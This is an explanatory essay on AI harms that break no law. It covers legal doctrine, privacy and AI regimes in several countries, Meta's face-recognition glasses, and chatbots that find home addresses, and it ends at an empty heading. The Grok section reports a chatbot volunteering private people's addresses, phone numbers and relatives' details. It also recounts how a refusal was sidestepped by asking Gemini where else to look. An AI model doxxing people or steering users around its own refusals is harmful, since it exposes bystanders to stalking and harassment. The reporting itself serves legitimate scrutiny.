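# Lawful harm from AI where privacy and ethics rules are weak

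## What it means for a harm to break no law

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes harm people without anyone breaking a law. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student in Michigan to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode among some 9,000 recorded incidents of harm from AI. American tort law, which lets one person claim damages from another for a wrong, allows some claims for distress alone, but a claim by the student could easily have failed. One kind requires severe distress that someone caused intentionally or recklessly, by extreme and outrageous conduct, and as far as anyone knows, nobody at Google wrote or intended the message. Most states also allow claims for distress that someone caused by carelessness, but only in limited circumstances.

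If so, the student suffered a lawful harm, meaning a real setback to someone's interests for which the law of that place gives no claim, penalty or remedy. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's sense, an event sets back an interest if it leaves that interest worse off than it would have been had the event never happened. This test doesn't depend on the law, so whether the harmed person can do anything about the harm is a separate question, and the answer varies with the country and the year. Lawyers call a harm cognizable when courts recognise it as grounds for a claim.

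### Loss without legal injury

The idea is much older than computers and has a Latin name, *damnum absque injuria*, which means loss without legal injury. *Injuria* here is the violation of a right. The usual example is a business competitor. Someone opens a burger stand beside an existing one and takes half its customers. The newcomer knowingly caused a real loss, but the first owner had no right to those customers and so has no claim.

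Something similar may have happened to a group of independent Turkish media outlets in November 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues write that changes to Google's search algorithms cut the outlets' traffic by 60–80%. This looks like the same kind of loss as the burger seller's, though competition law may give the outlets an argument against a dominant search engine that a burger seller lacks against a rival. According to the blog AI Laws, tort law in many countries still does not compensate pure economic loss, which is lost money without bodily injury or property damage.

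The boundary between lawful and unlawful harm can move because judges change their minds about which suffering counts, even when people suffer no differently than before. This happened with emotional distress. When the American lawyer Edward Weeks wrote a treatise on harms that break no law in 1879, the law counted fright or grief only alongside a physical injury. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the law professors Citron and Solove, quotes William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the twentieth century, who wrote in 1941 that judges had only "comparatively recent[ly]" begun to accept mental distress alone as a basis for suing. By 1965 the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, listed the intentional infliction of severe distress as a tort.

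Neither example proves that the law was defective. A rule that compensated every loss would make it impossible to open a shop or build a house. To judge whether the law failed when an AI system lawfully hurt someone, one has to ask whether legislators and judges meant to leave the loss uncompensated or never considered such a case.

### Four types of algorithmic harm

The legal scholar Sylvia Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, sorts the harms that AI systems do by the interest they set back.

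Eroded privacy is the most familiar of these harms. It covers the mass collection of personal data (information that relates to an identified or identifiable person). It also covers what Lu calls the generation of personal data, in which a system uses other data to infer something the person never disclosed. Lu's example is MedBase200, a data broker (a company that collects and sells information about people it has no direct dealings with), which sorted people into groups such as "AIDS patients".

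Undermined autonomy means interference with a person's choices, either through deception and pressure or through content tailored to their weaknesses. Lu borrows the term "hypernudge" for the subtler version, in which software keeps rearranging the options a user sees based on what it has learned about them. All the options remain available, but the user drifts toward the one that suits the company.

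Diminished equality covers systems that work worse for some groups, spread prejudice in their output, or decide unfairly. Lu's leading case is a widely used American health-care algorithm that rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients, so they got less help. Lu attributes this partly to unrepresentative data. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the bias in 2019, instead said it arose because the software predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and the health system had been spending less on Black patients. The difference matters legally because discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on protected characteristics such as race, but a cost forecast need not include race.

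Under impaired safety Lu includes mental as well as physical health, so the category runs from driverless cars to feeds that keep teenagers scrolling.

The typology does not cover legality, and several of Lu's examples were unlawful or not clearly lawful. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a family in that position can bring an ordinary wrongful death claim. The harms that fall outside the law tend to be those Lu describes as intangible and cumulative, where each instance looks trivial, nobody feels it at the time, and the damage builds up over months and across many companies.

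Two further factors make all four types worse. The first, which Lu calls "accountability paucity", is a shortage of people who must answer for the harm. Within a company, one team gathers the data, another trains the model and a third designs the product, often with nobody responsible for the result. Victims have only laws written for other problems. The second factor is algorithmic opacity. Modern systems are hard even for their makers to understand, and companies claim trade secrecy over them and rarely publish what they know about the damage. In Lu's example, an employer rejects a job applicant because software has predicted poor health from old social media posts. Some disability or employment law might well forbid this, but the applicant never learns of the prediction and so never asks whether it was legal.

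### Why courts turn privacy claims away

The difference between a harm and a harm that courts recognize is easiest to see in privacy law, because American judges have ruled on it so often. Citron and Solove collect the rulings, in which judges object that the harm is too small, too uncertain or merely emotional.

A single unwanted email or broken promise about data does a person very little harm. The total harm is large when thousands of firms do the same to millions of people, but a judge considers the harm to the individual plaintiff. In contract cases, judges usually require plaintiffs to show economic loss. A federal court in California held in a 2012 case against Yahoo that disclosing personal information could not support a contract claim unless the plaintiff showed actual harm.

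Uncertainty about future harm is harder to overcome. Stolen or shared data may lead to fraud in five years, or never. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and activists believed that the US National Security Agency was intercepting their conversations with people abroad, and some paid to travel so they could talk to clients in person. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that surveillance of them was "certainly impending". Citron and Solove point out that they could not prove this because the programme was secret.

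The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle personal records, does not allow people to recover damages for emotional distress alone. The Supreme Court settled this in two cases. *Doe v. Chao* (2004) arose after the Department of Labor disclosed the Social Security numbers of people claiming black lung benefits. The lead plaintiff described being torn "all to pieces" by worry, but the Court held that even the statute's minimum award was open only to people who proved actual damages. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), it held that distress alone does not count as actual damages. Three justices dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the Act partly to protect people from embarrassment.

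Citron and Solove write as advocates who want judges to accept more of these harms, and their own material shows that courts already compensate people for distress alone under the older privacy torts, such as publishing embarrassing private facts about someone. Judges hardly ever question distress as the basis for those claims. They are more resistant when the complaint concerns the collection and use of data, which those torts were not made for.

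The judges' position also has some merit. Anxiety is easy to allege and hard to check, and a fixed award of a few hundred dollars, multiplied across a class of millions, can ruin a company over an error that hurt almost no one. Citron and Solove reply that many of these lawsuits are meant to enforce a statute, not to compensate anyone, so proof of harm is irrelevant. That is persuasive where a legislature has clearly chosen to enforce a statute through private lawsuits, but it is less helpful to a plaintiff who has no statute to enforce.

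### TransUnion v. Ramirez

Even a clear statute may not be enough, because a federal court can hear a case only from a plaintiff with standing, which requires a concrete injury. If the injury is intangible, judges ask whether it has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted.

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit-reporting company that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as potential terrorists. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires such companies to take reasonable steps to be accurate. Its private right of action lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, and the Act sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation. A jury found for the whole class, but the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of its members had standing to sue. TransUnion had sent their false reports to businesses, and the Court found that this injury resembled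 defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false flag in their files, but no business had received it, so the Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm. The majority compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

Justice Thomas objected in dissent that courts had traditionally let people sue over violations of their private rights without proving damage. Citron and Solove add that the "close relationship" test is too vague to make results predictable. Lawyers are still looking for ways to meet it. *Digital Dram Shops and Intoxicating Algorithms* (Clark, 2026) proposes comparing online platforms to dram shops, bars that are liable for the damage done by customers they have made drunk.

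The ruling restricts only federal courts. State courts generally do not apply the federal standing rule, and regulators can still act. What TransUnion did to the 6,332 people was still illegal, even though they lost their claim in federal court.

### Five reasons a harm can be lawful

Where the conduct really did break no law, the explanation is usually one of these:

1. No rule covers the subject. Lu notes that US federal law gives consumers no right to challenge the correlations that an algorithm draws from their data, even when a company uses them to steer what people buy.
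2. A definition leaves the conduct out. The European Union bans manipulative AI only if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm", so a long run of small manipulations can escape the ban.
3. The person formally consented. A user clicks "agree" under a notice broad enough to permit uses that nobody has yet thought of.
4. Courts do not recognise the harm, or nobody is entitled to sue. Distress that falls short of "severe" is not enough for the American tort of intentionally inflicting it, and disinformation hurts the public at large, so it rarely gives any one person a claim.
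5. The rule does not bind that actor. The EU's AI statute puts duties on organisations that use AI systems, but not on a private person who uses one at home for personal purposes.

Several of these often apply at once, especially when the harm comes from an inference. The person agreed to hand over data that looked harmless, the statute protects only that data, and the damaging conclusion is drawn later and elsewhere. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* argues that data-protection law in general holds companies accountable for breaking a promise in a privacy policy or skipping a required procedure, but often not for harm from what their systems infer.

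There is some evidence that ordinary people also see the harm in how data is used rather than in its disclosure. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, asked 400 college and university students about AI that infers personal traits to predict who will drop out of a course or who should get a job. The students expected the use of demographic or personality data to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less inclined to call such data private. The study measured students' fears, not actual harms, but it suggests that a law built around keeping private data secret misses much of what people want protection from.

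Illegal conduct that goes unpunished is different from lawful harm. The village of Palatine, Illinois, printed drivers' personal details, including height and weight, on parking tickets left under windshield wipers. Citron and Solove say this clearly violated a federal statute on drivers' records, yet in 2015 a federal appeals court awarded nothing to the driver who sued, because harm had not been proven. Regulators also have few staff. In one year Americans made 47,704 complaints under the federal law on unsolicited telemarketing, and the agency in charge issued 23 citations. California's consumer privacy statute lets individuals sue only over data security breaches and leaves its other violations to officials. Victims in such cases may end up with as little as the victims of a lawful harm, but the remedy is to enforce the existing rule or let victims enforce it, since a new prohibition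 would add nothing.

Some conduct fits neither description, because nobody has yet taken it to court. Then the honest label is "disputed" or "untested".

### Four kinds of national framework

Which of the five reasons applies depends heavily on the country. The European Union has the fullest set of rules, with a comprehensive data-protection law and a statute on AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers nearly all handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It exempts purely personal or household activity. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. It must meet stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, or body measurements used to identify someone (biometric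 data), such as a numerical template of a face. People can see their data, object to some uses and, with exceptions, refuse important decisions made solely by a machine. They can also complain to a regulator and claim compensation, which can cover distress, unlike in *Cooper*. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a claimant must prove some damage, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

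The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that start in stages, works more like product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by risk:

| Level of risk | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of face images; manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Nobody may sell or use them |
| High | Systems for hiring, or for remote biometric identification | Risk management, sound data, logs, human oversight |
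| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Most other systems | Nothing further |

Fines for a banned practice reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lu criticizes the Act for assessing systems one by one, which places feeds and recommendations whose harm accumulates in the lower risk levels, and for giving victims few means of challenge. People can complain to an authority, but the Act creates no claim for damages, so they must seek those under other law, such as the GDPR or national tort law. AI Laws points out that the rules on non-material harm differ considerably between member states.

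The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Separate statutes cover particular sectors, such as credit reporting, video rental records and drivers' records, and discrimination law covers areas like lending and housing. The Federal Trade Commission fills some of the gaps through its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, but a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and the agency does not usually count emotional harm as substantial. States add their own laws, which vary widely in effect. Illinois lets individuals sue over the misuse of biometric data, and Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such lawsuit. The company switched off face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, which was, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, eight months after a court approved the settlement. Most Americans whose faces Facebook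 had analysed lived in states where they could not have brought such a suit.

Japan governs AI through soft law, meaning principles and guidelines that carry no legal penalty. Lu calls the approach "ethical activism" and traces it from the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the AI Utilization Guidelines, both of 2019, to governance guidelines of 2022 that encourage companies to publish how they manage AI risks. The Social Principles applied only to developers, and Lu praises the Utilization Guidelines for also covering business users and data providers. But companies may follow any of these texts fully, partly or not at all, and are unlikely to volunteer bad news about themselves. Soft law does not govern all data, because Japan has had a binding law on personal information since 2003. In May 2025, after Lu's draft, the Japanese parliament also passed an AI Promotion Act. It lets the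 government investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights and issue guidance to the companies involved, but it imposes no fines and gives victims no legal claim. Lu's description of Japanese AI policy still largely holds, though the guidelines now have a basis in statute.

Finally, some countries have no general data-protection law. India had none until its parliament passed one in 2023. People in such countries have only whatever protection the constitution, the criminal code, tort law and the rules for banks or telephone companies provide. A constitutional right to privacy, where one exists, mainly restricts the state, so private companies have wide freedom.

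### What incident databases can show

The dataset of AI incidents compiled by Allmendinger and colleagues cannot show what percentage of incidents were lawful, because it does not record whether anyone broke a law. It merges three public databases and removes duplicates: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. For each one, it records the kind of risk, who suffered, where in the system's use the harm arose, and which organisation provided or deployed the system.

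The study offers indirect evidence. To find out whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI does, the researchers compared 1,901 of the incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The filings named the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms that may cost them money, and that harm to the public at large seldom does because it rarely gives any individual a claim. This fits the fourth reason in the list above, but the researchers say their findings don't prove it. They could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost, so a company may have faced a real risk and not disclosed it.

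The raw counts are even weaker evidence. The databases depend on press coverage, which favours large companies and the English-speaking world, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the matched sample. Lawful harm is probably even more under-represented, because lawsuits and fines attract coverage, and a person who never learns why an application failed has no story to give a reporter. The databases can therefore show that a kind of harm occurs and help researchers find cases, but judging whether a case was lawful requires examining its facts and the local rules.

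## Smart glasses that name strangers

People walking down a street show their faces to everyone on it, but hardly anyone there can name them, mostly because human memory is limited and not because of any statute. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) calls this "practical anonymity" in the Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Glasses with a camera and face recognition could end it, and in parts of the United States the person identified would probably have no legal claim against anyone.

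### From a face to a name

To identify a passer-by, smart glasses first take a picture. Software finds the face in it and turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. The software then compares this template with stored ones, each linked to a name. If one of them is similar enough, the wearer sees or hears the name linked to it.

In Meta's system for its glasses, a template is a list of 2,048 numbers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that examined the code. Two pictures of the same person rarely produce the same list, because light, angle and expression differ, so the software measures how close two lists are and reports a match when they are closer than some threshold. A stricter threshold makes the software less likely to confuse strangers with each other but more likely to miss people it should recognise.

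False matches also become more likely as the number of stored faces grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If it compares a passer-by with a wearer's 500 contacts, the chance of a false match is about 0.05%. If it compares the same person with a billion faces from the web, it should produce around a thousand false matches. A search that large returns a list of lookalikes, and someone has to use other clues to identify the right person.

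### The Harvard demonstration

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built such a system, called I-XRAY, from products anyone could buy. According to PetaPixel's *These Meta Smart Glasses Reveal a Person's Private Details* (2024), a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to Instagram while a computer program scanned the stream for faces. When the program found one, it looked the person up online and sent the results to a phone app, including the person's name, address, phone number and parents' names.

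The students searched for faces with PimEyes, a commercial search engine that takes a picture of a face and finds other pictures of the same face on the web. PimEyes returns web pages rather than names, so they also needed a way to extract information from the pages. ID Tech Wire's *Harvard Students Connect Meta Ray-Bans to PimEyes Face Search, Provoking Privacy Concerns* reports that they used a large language model to compile the details. They got home addresses from public databases of the kind that data brokers run.

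The students used the glasses to identify people who did not know about the project. According to Core77, they found one young woman's home address and her parents' names almost immediately. On public transport, they looked up two strangers and then approached them, pretending to recognise one and to have met the other. In 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, Nguyen said that the project was meant to raise awareness and that the pair would not release their code. However, a swindler could use the same method to start a conversation and would have no reason to reveal the trick afterwards.

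PimEyes says it is for finding pictures of yourself, but the students had no trouble using it to search for others. They could not easily have used its better-known rival, Clearview AI, an American company that has copied billions of pictures of faces from the web and sells searches mainly to police. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit that the ACLU had brought under Illinois's biometric law, and agreed not to sell access to its database to most private buyers anywhere in the United States. PimEyes was not a party to the settlement and remained available to the public.

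Meta responded to the demonstration by pointing to the small white light on the frame that shows when the glasses are recording. People who see the light may realize there is a camera, but they can't tell from it that someone is looking up their name.

### NameTag

Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped it over technical problems and ethical concerns. By early 2025, its staff were discussing how to release the feature, known internally as NameTag. The glasses became a commercial success, with more than 7 million sold in 2025.

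The Oman Observer article quotes an internal document of May 2025 in which Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". Reality Labs planned to launch NameTag "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. Attendees at a conference for blind people would get it first.

Meta had not decided whom NameTag would recognise. One option was people the wearer was already connected to on a Meta platform, and another was anyone with a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram, including strangers. Two people familiar with the plans said the feature would not let a wearer look up just anyone. That makes it narrower than I-XRAY, but many people have public Instagram accounts, and few opened them to let strangers identify them in the street.

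On the day the *Times* published, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and nine states to block the plan. EPIC (2026) warned that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter from 64 organisations, which objected that the feature would harm people whether or not they used Meta's products or knew about the feature. In April more than 70 groups, led by the ACLU, signed a similar letter.

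On 4 June 2026 the magazine *WIRED* reported that much of NameTag was already on people's phones. According to Horne's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, Meta had been adding the code since January to Meta AI, the app that owners use with their glasses, but had not switched the feature on. Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* adds that the app contained three AI models, one to detect faces, one to crop them and one to turn them into biometric data. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, though many of them can't have owned the glasses.

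EFF confirmed that the code was there. It also reported that another researcher had connected a phone to a computer, manually added a face to the app's database, and found that the glasses detected that face when it came into view. Meta replied, as quoted in Futurism, that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that the company was only exploring the idea. Meta had shipped the code to consumers, though not as a feature they could use. It removed the code a day after the report, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The removal does not commit Meta to abandoning the plan.

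No one has yet shown that a stranger has used NameTag to name a member of the public. On 4 September 2026, residents of Illinois and California sued Meta in a federal court in Chicago over a different harm, claiming that it had used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag without consent. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that Meta extracted and stored biometric data from the pictures, and make a similar claim about its image generators, Emu and Muse Image. According to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026), the plaintiffs say that the pictures included people who don't use Meta's services. They want damages and a court order for Meta to stop. The court has not yet decided whether they may sue on behalf of everyone affected. Meta has said that it is not building a central database of faces.

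It is less clear whether consumers can already buy glasses that name strangers. Police have used them since at least 2018, when railway officers in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou wore a model made by LLVision to check travellers against a police list. Meta told the *Times* that "some products already exist in the market", and Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes Meta as saying that its competitors offer face recognition. Meta named no product in either statement, and it has an interest in not appearing to be first. The Harvard students managed with ordinary glasses and a search engine, so a determined buyer doesn't need a finished product.

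### A bystander in a state with no biometric statute

Pérez wrote in *Harvard Students Modified Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to Identify Strangers on the Street* that both Meta and privacy laws prevent this kind of use. Whether the law prevents it depends on where the bystander is.

Suppose a woman leaves a clinic in a state with no law on biometric data, and a stranger learns her name through smart glasses. Her obvious claim against the stranger is intrusion upon seclusion, the American tort that covers offensive prying into someone's private affairs. But courts generally hold that watching or photographing a person on a public street does not intrude on any seclusion. The tort of publishing private facts fails as well, because the stranger has published nothing. Her lawyer could argue that her name and the clinic together reveal something private that a glance would not. The Supreme Court accepted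 a related idea in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it held that police usually need a warrant to obtain the record of a phone's past movements, but that ruling limits the government, not private individuals.

If the wearer then follows the stranger or keeps turning up at her door, the police can act under stalking law. Such laws usually require repeated conduct, so they apply only after the wearer has used her name to do something else, and identifying her remains legal.

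A claim against the company looks no better. In 2023 the FTC used its power over unfair practices to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and staff had followed or accused them. Those customers were harmed by errors, and it would be harder to present a correct identification with no visible consequences as a substantial injury.

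Meta is also bound by a settlement with the FTC. According to EFF, the company paid $5 billion and agreed in 2019 to obtain consent before running face recognition on users. That requirement does not cover bystanders without Meta accounts, because they are not users. The settlement also requires Meta to review new products for privacy risks, but the company relaxed those reviews in January 2025. In a recording obtained by the *Times*, a director of risk review told staff that the change would "push the bounds" of the agreement. If Meta broke the agreement, it would answer to the FTC, and the woman outside the clinic could not enforce it herself.

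People who buy the glasses have more legal protection than the people they film. In March 2026 two customers sued Meta and Luxottica of America, claiming that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" had misled them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* explains that the customers object to how poorly Meta disclosed that it transmits and processes footage and lets people review it. According to Gioino's *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (2026), workers who label such footage have reportedly seen people undressing. Customers can claim that the advertising was false, but people who were merely filmed bought nothing and relied on no slogan.

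EFF counts dozens of state laws that treat biometric information as sensitive, many of them general privacy statutes. These mostly bind businesses above a certain size, so they don't cover the wearer, and they usually leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. State enforcement can still lead to large settlements. Texas's biometric statute gives individuals no right to sue, but in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle the state's claims over Facebook's old face recognition system. Where a state has neither kind of statute, the harm to the woman is lawful because no rule covers what was done to her.

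### The same bystander in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, covering scans of "face geometry" among other measurements. Under the Act, as quoted in the complaint in *Natalie Delgado v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a private entity may not "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" these measurements unless it first gives written notice and gets written consent. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not prove any further harm. Many American privacy claims fail because plaintiffs can't prove such harm.

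The Act defines a private entity to include any individual, and it has no exception for personal use. On a plain reading, a wearer who runs face recognition on a passer-by in Chicago without written consent breaks the law. This is hard to enforce in practice, because the passer-by would have to notice, identify the wearer, and decide that $5,000 was worth a lawsuit. Lawyers also prefer to sue companies on behalf of thousands of people at once.

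Meta's liability may depend on where the face templates are stored. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the face templates that customers store on their own iPhones. Sumsub reports that NameTag would likewise compare faces with templates on the wearer's phone, so Meta could argue that only the wearer collects anything. The comparison with Apple is imperfect because passers-by, unlike iPhone owners, don't choose to have their faces scanned. It would be weaker still if Meta had made the stored templates itself from uploaded photographs, as the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit allege.

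The Act may not protect people whom the glasses scan but fail to recognise. To find one friend in a crowd, the software must make a template of every face in view, and EFF concludes that Meta "cannot possibly obtain consent from everyone". But Facebook has already won a case on similar facts, *Zellmer v. Meta*, which *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* (Goldman, 2024) lists among the important rulings on the Act. The plaintiff had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook had scanned them for faces it knew. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted that the Act protects non-users, but ruled for Facebook because the numbers it derived from an unrecognised face could not identify anyone. By that reasoning, the woman outside the clinic has a claim if the glasses name her, but the people walking beside her may not.

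But MediaPost's *Messenger Users Can Proceed With Biometric Privacy Claim Against Meta* reports that in September 2024 another judge, in southern Illinois, refused to dismiss a claim over Messenger's video effects, such as cat whiskers that follow a user's face. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case suggests the Act is hindering useful products. He is also irritated by lawsuits under it against services that scan faces to check ages or use blocklists to stop images of child abuse. His criticism is fair, because the Act treats a cartoon filter much like a surveillance tool. However, it is also one of the few American laws that give strangers grounds to sue when someone uses a camera to identify them.

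### The same bystander in the European Union

The GDPR's conditions for sensitive data generally allow using a biometric template to identify someone only if that person has explicitly consented, which a passer-by has not done, or if one of a few narrow exceptions applies.

The wearer would probably invoke the exemption for purely personal or household activity. The EU's Court of Justice read that exemption narrowly in 2014, when it held that a Czech homeowner was not covered because his security camera also filmed the street, even though he only wanted to protect his family. Glasses worn outdoors film little except public space, so the wearer would probably be legally responsible for the data, and the bystander could complain to a regulator or claim compensation. As in Illinois, she would first have to find out who the wearer was.

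A company is responsible under the GDPR if it decides, alone or with others, why and how to use the data. Meta would clearly be responsible if it built templates from Instagram pictures on its own servers. It would have a better defence if everything ran on the wearer's phone and Meta saw none of the data, because the GDPR puts its duties on those who handle data rather than those who only make the tools.

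European regulators are stricter than the American court in *Zellmer* about people whom the software doesn't recognise. In its guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to this, but the Board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest whose face it scans has agreed too. If the same reasoning applies to glasses, even a version of NameTag limited to consenting friends would be hard to use legally in a European street.

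The EU's AI Act only partly covers smart glasses that name strangers. Its ban on untargeted scraping of face images threatens search engines like Clearview's, but its ban on identifying people in public in real time applies only to law enforcement, and its duties do not bind private wearers. Fines under strict privacy rules may also go unpaid. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million since 2022, but the company has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it.

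Most of the European action in 2026 has concerned the glasses' cameras more than their use in identifying people. In August a German advocacy group lodged a criminal complaint over Meta's glasses, arguing that they violate privacy laws. Such a complaint is a request for prosecutors to investigate and does not establish that a law was broken. German law forbids cameras and microphones disguised as everyday objects if they are especially suited to, and intended for, secret recording. This unusual provision could apply to makers and sellers as well as wearers, though a visible warning light would help Meta's defence.

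*How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) mentions the German complaint and a rumour that the European Data Protection Board is drafting new rules on the glasses. The Board can explain how it reads the GDPR, and national regulators tend to follow, but it can't create new offences. In Britain, which is outside the EU but has kept a version of the GDPR, restaurants and other venues have banned the glasses. A restaurant can ask a customer to take them off or leave, but it can't control their use on the pavement outside. A petition asks Parliament to ban the sale of the glasses. By October, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) was reporting bans and investigations in several parts of the world.

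### Do recording laws cover identification?

Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, and considers demands for special rules premature. People once raised the same fears about cameras and then about smartphones. Someone with a phone can livestream all day without a warning light. All 50 states have laws on recording conversations, many dating from the 1960s. New York's courts, which have banned smart glasses in their buildings, already forbade visitors to film with phones. Ambrose would close specific gaps in existing rules. For example, legislators could ban accessories, already on sale, that block the recording light without setting off Meta's tamper detection, as they have banned radar jammers and covers that hide licence plates from toll cameras.

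Ambrose also argues that restrictions would deprive disabled people of some benefits. Blind people can ask the glasses to identify objects or warn them of hazards, neither of which requires face recognition. There is a good case for face recognition too, because blind people often have to wait for a friend to speak, whereas sighted people can recognise one across a room. Mike Buckley, who runs Be My Eyes, an accessibility company that works with Meta, calls face recognition "so important and powerful" for people with little or no sight. The president of the National Federation of the Blind told the *Times* he would support offering the glasses to people at its conference.

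Ambrose's argument is fairly strong for covert filming. A man who secretly films in a changing room commits a crime in most places whether he uses a phone or glasses, so a new statute about glasses would add little. The argument is weaker for identification. Laws on recording conversations protect speech, but glasses can name a person who says nothing. They also don't need to keep a recording, because the software can make a template from a single frame, compare it and delete both within a second. A statute that forbids recording in certain places would not apply on a street where filming is legal, and the template is not a recording in any ordinary sense.

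The comparison with phones is valid but limited. Anyone can photograph a stranger and upload the picture to PimEyes, and most American states did not forbid that before smart glasses existed. The legal gap is therefore older than the glasses, but existing law still does not fill it. Glasses make the gap easier to exploit because the wearer does not have to raise a phone or even decide whom to look up. Meta is working on what it calls "super sensing" glasses, which would run their cameras and sensors continuously to keep a record of the wearer's day, with face recognition as a central feature. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has questioned whether the glasses should keep their warning light on.

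A law could forbid anyone to match a stranger's face without consent, whatever the device, with an exception for blind people who want to recognise those they know. Ambrose prefers a comprehensive federal privacy law to rules for a particular technology. Such a law could help the woman outside the clinic, but only if it bound private individuals as well as companies. Most of the general privacy laws that American states have passed so far do not bind individuals.

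## Chatbots that find home addresses and unmask anonymous accounts

A chatbot that can search the web may be able to find someone's home address from their name alone. A similar system can sometimes identify the author of anonymous posts if it has enough of them. Neither search is illegal in most of the United States, although what the user does with the results may be.

### The Grok address test

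In December 2025 the technology site Futurism entered the names of 33 private individuals into the free web version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Some of the prompts were just a name and the word "address". Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok immediately gave the correct current home address for ten of the names. For seven others it gave a former address, for four a workplace, and for 12 the details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright once. These counts add up to 34, so one name was probably counted twice.

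Grok often added details nobody had asked for, such as phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. One answer named several of the person's children. The wrong answers could also do harm, since a user looking for an enemy might go to a stranger's home.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, which shows that their developers had built in an obstacle that xAI had not. Grok let users look up strangers, although doing so may have broken xAI's terms of service, which forbid using it for "violating a person's privacy". xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. The test was small and the reporters chose the names, so it does not show that Grok could find 30% of Americans.

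A chatbot's refusal to provide a home address can be easy to get around. In January 2026, for *Dear Chatbots*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) asked four other chatbots whether they could provide "someone's home address". Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, though Sherman had not named anyone for them to look up. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find an address. Gemini named four people-search websites, described one as a popular free option, and added county property-tax maps, voter rolls and court files. ChatGPT described the same kinds of source without naming any website, but listed ten when Sherman asked for the top ten. Both chatbots warned that using an address to stalk or harass someone is illegal.

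### From public records to a chatbot

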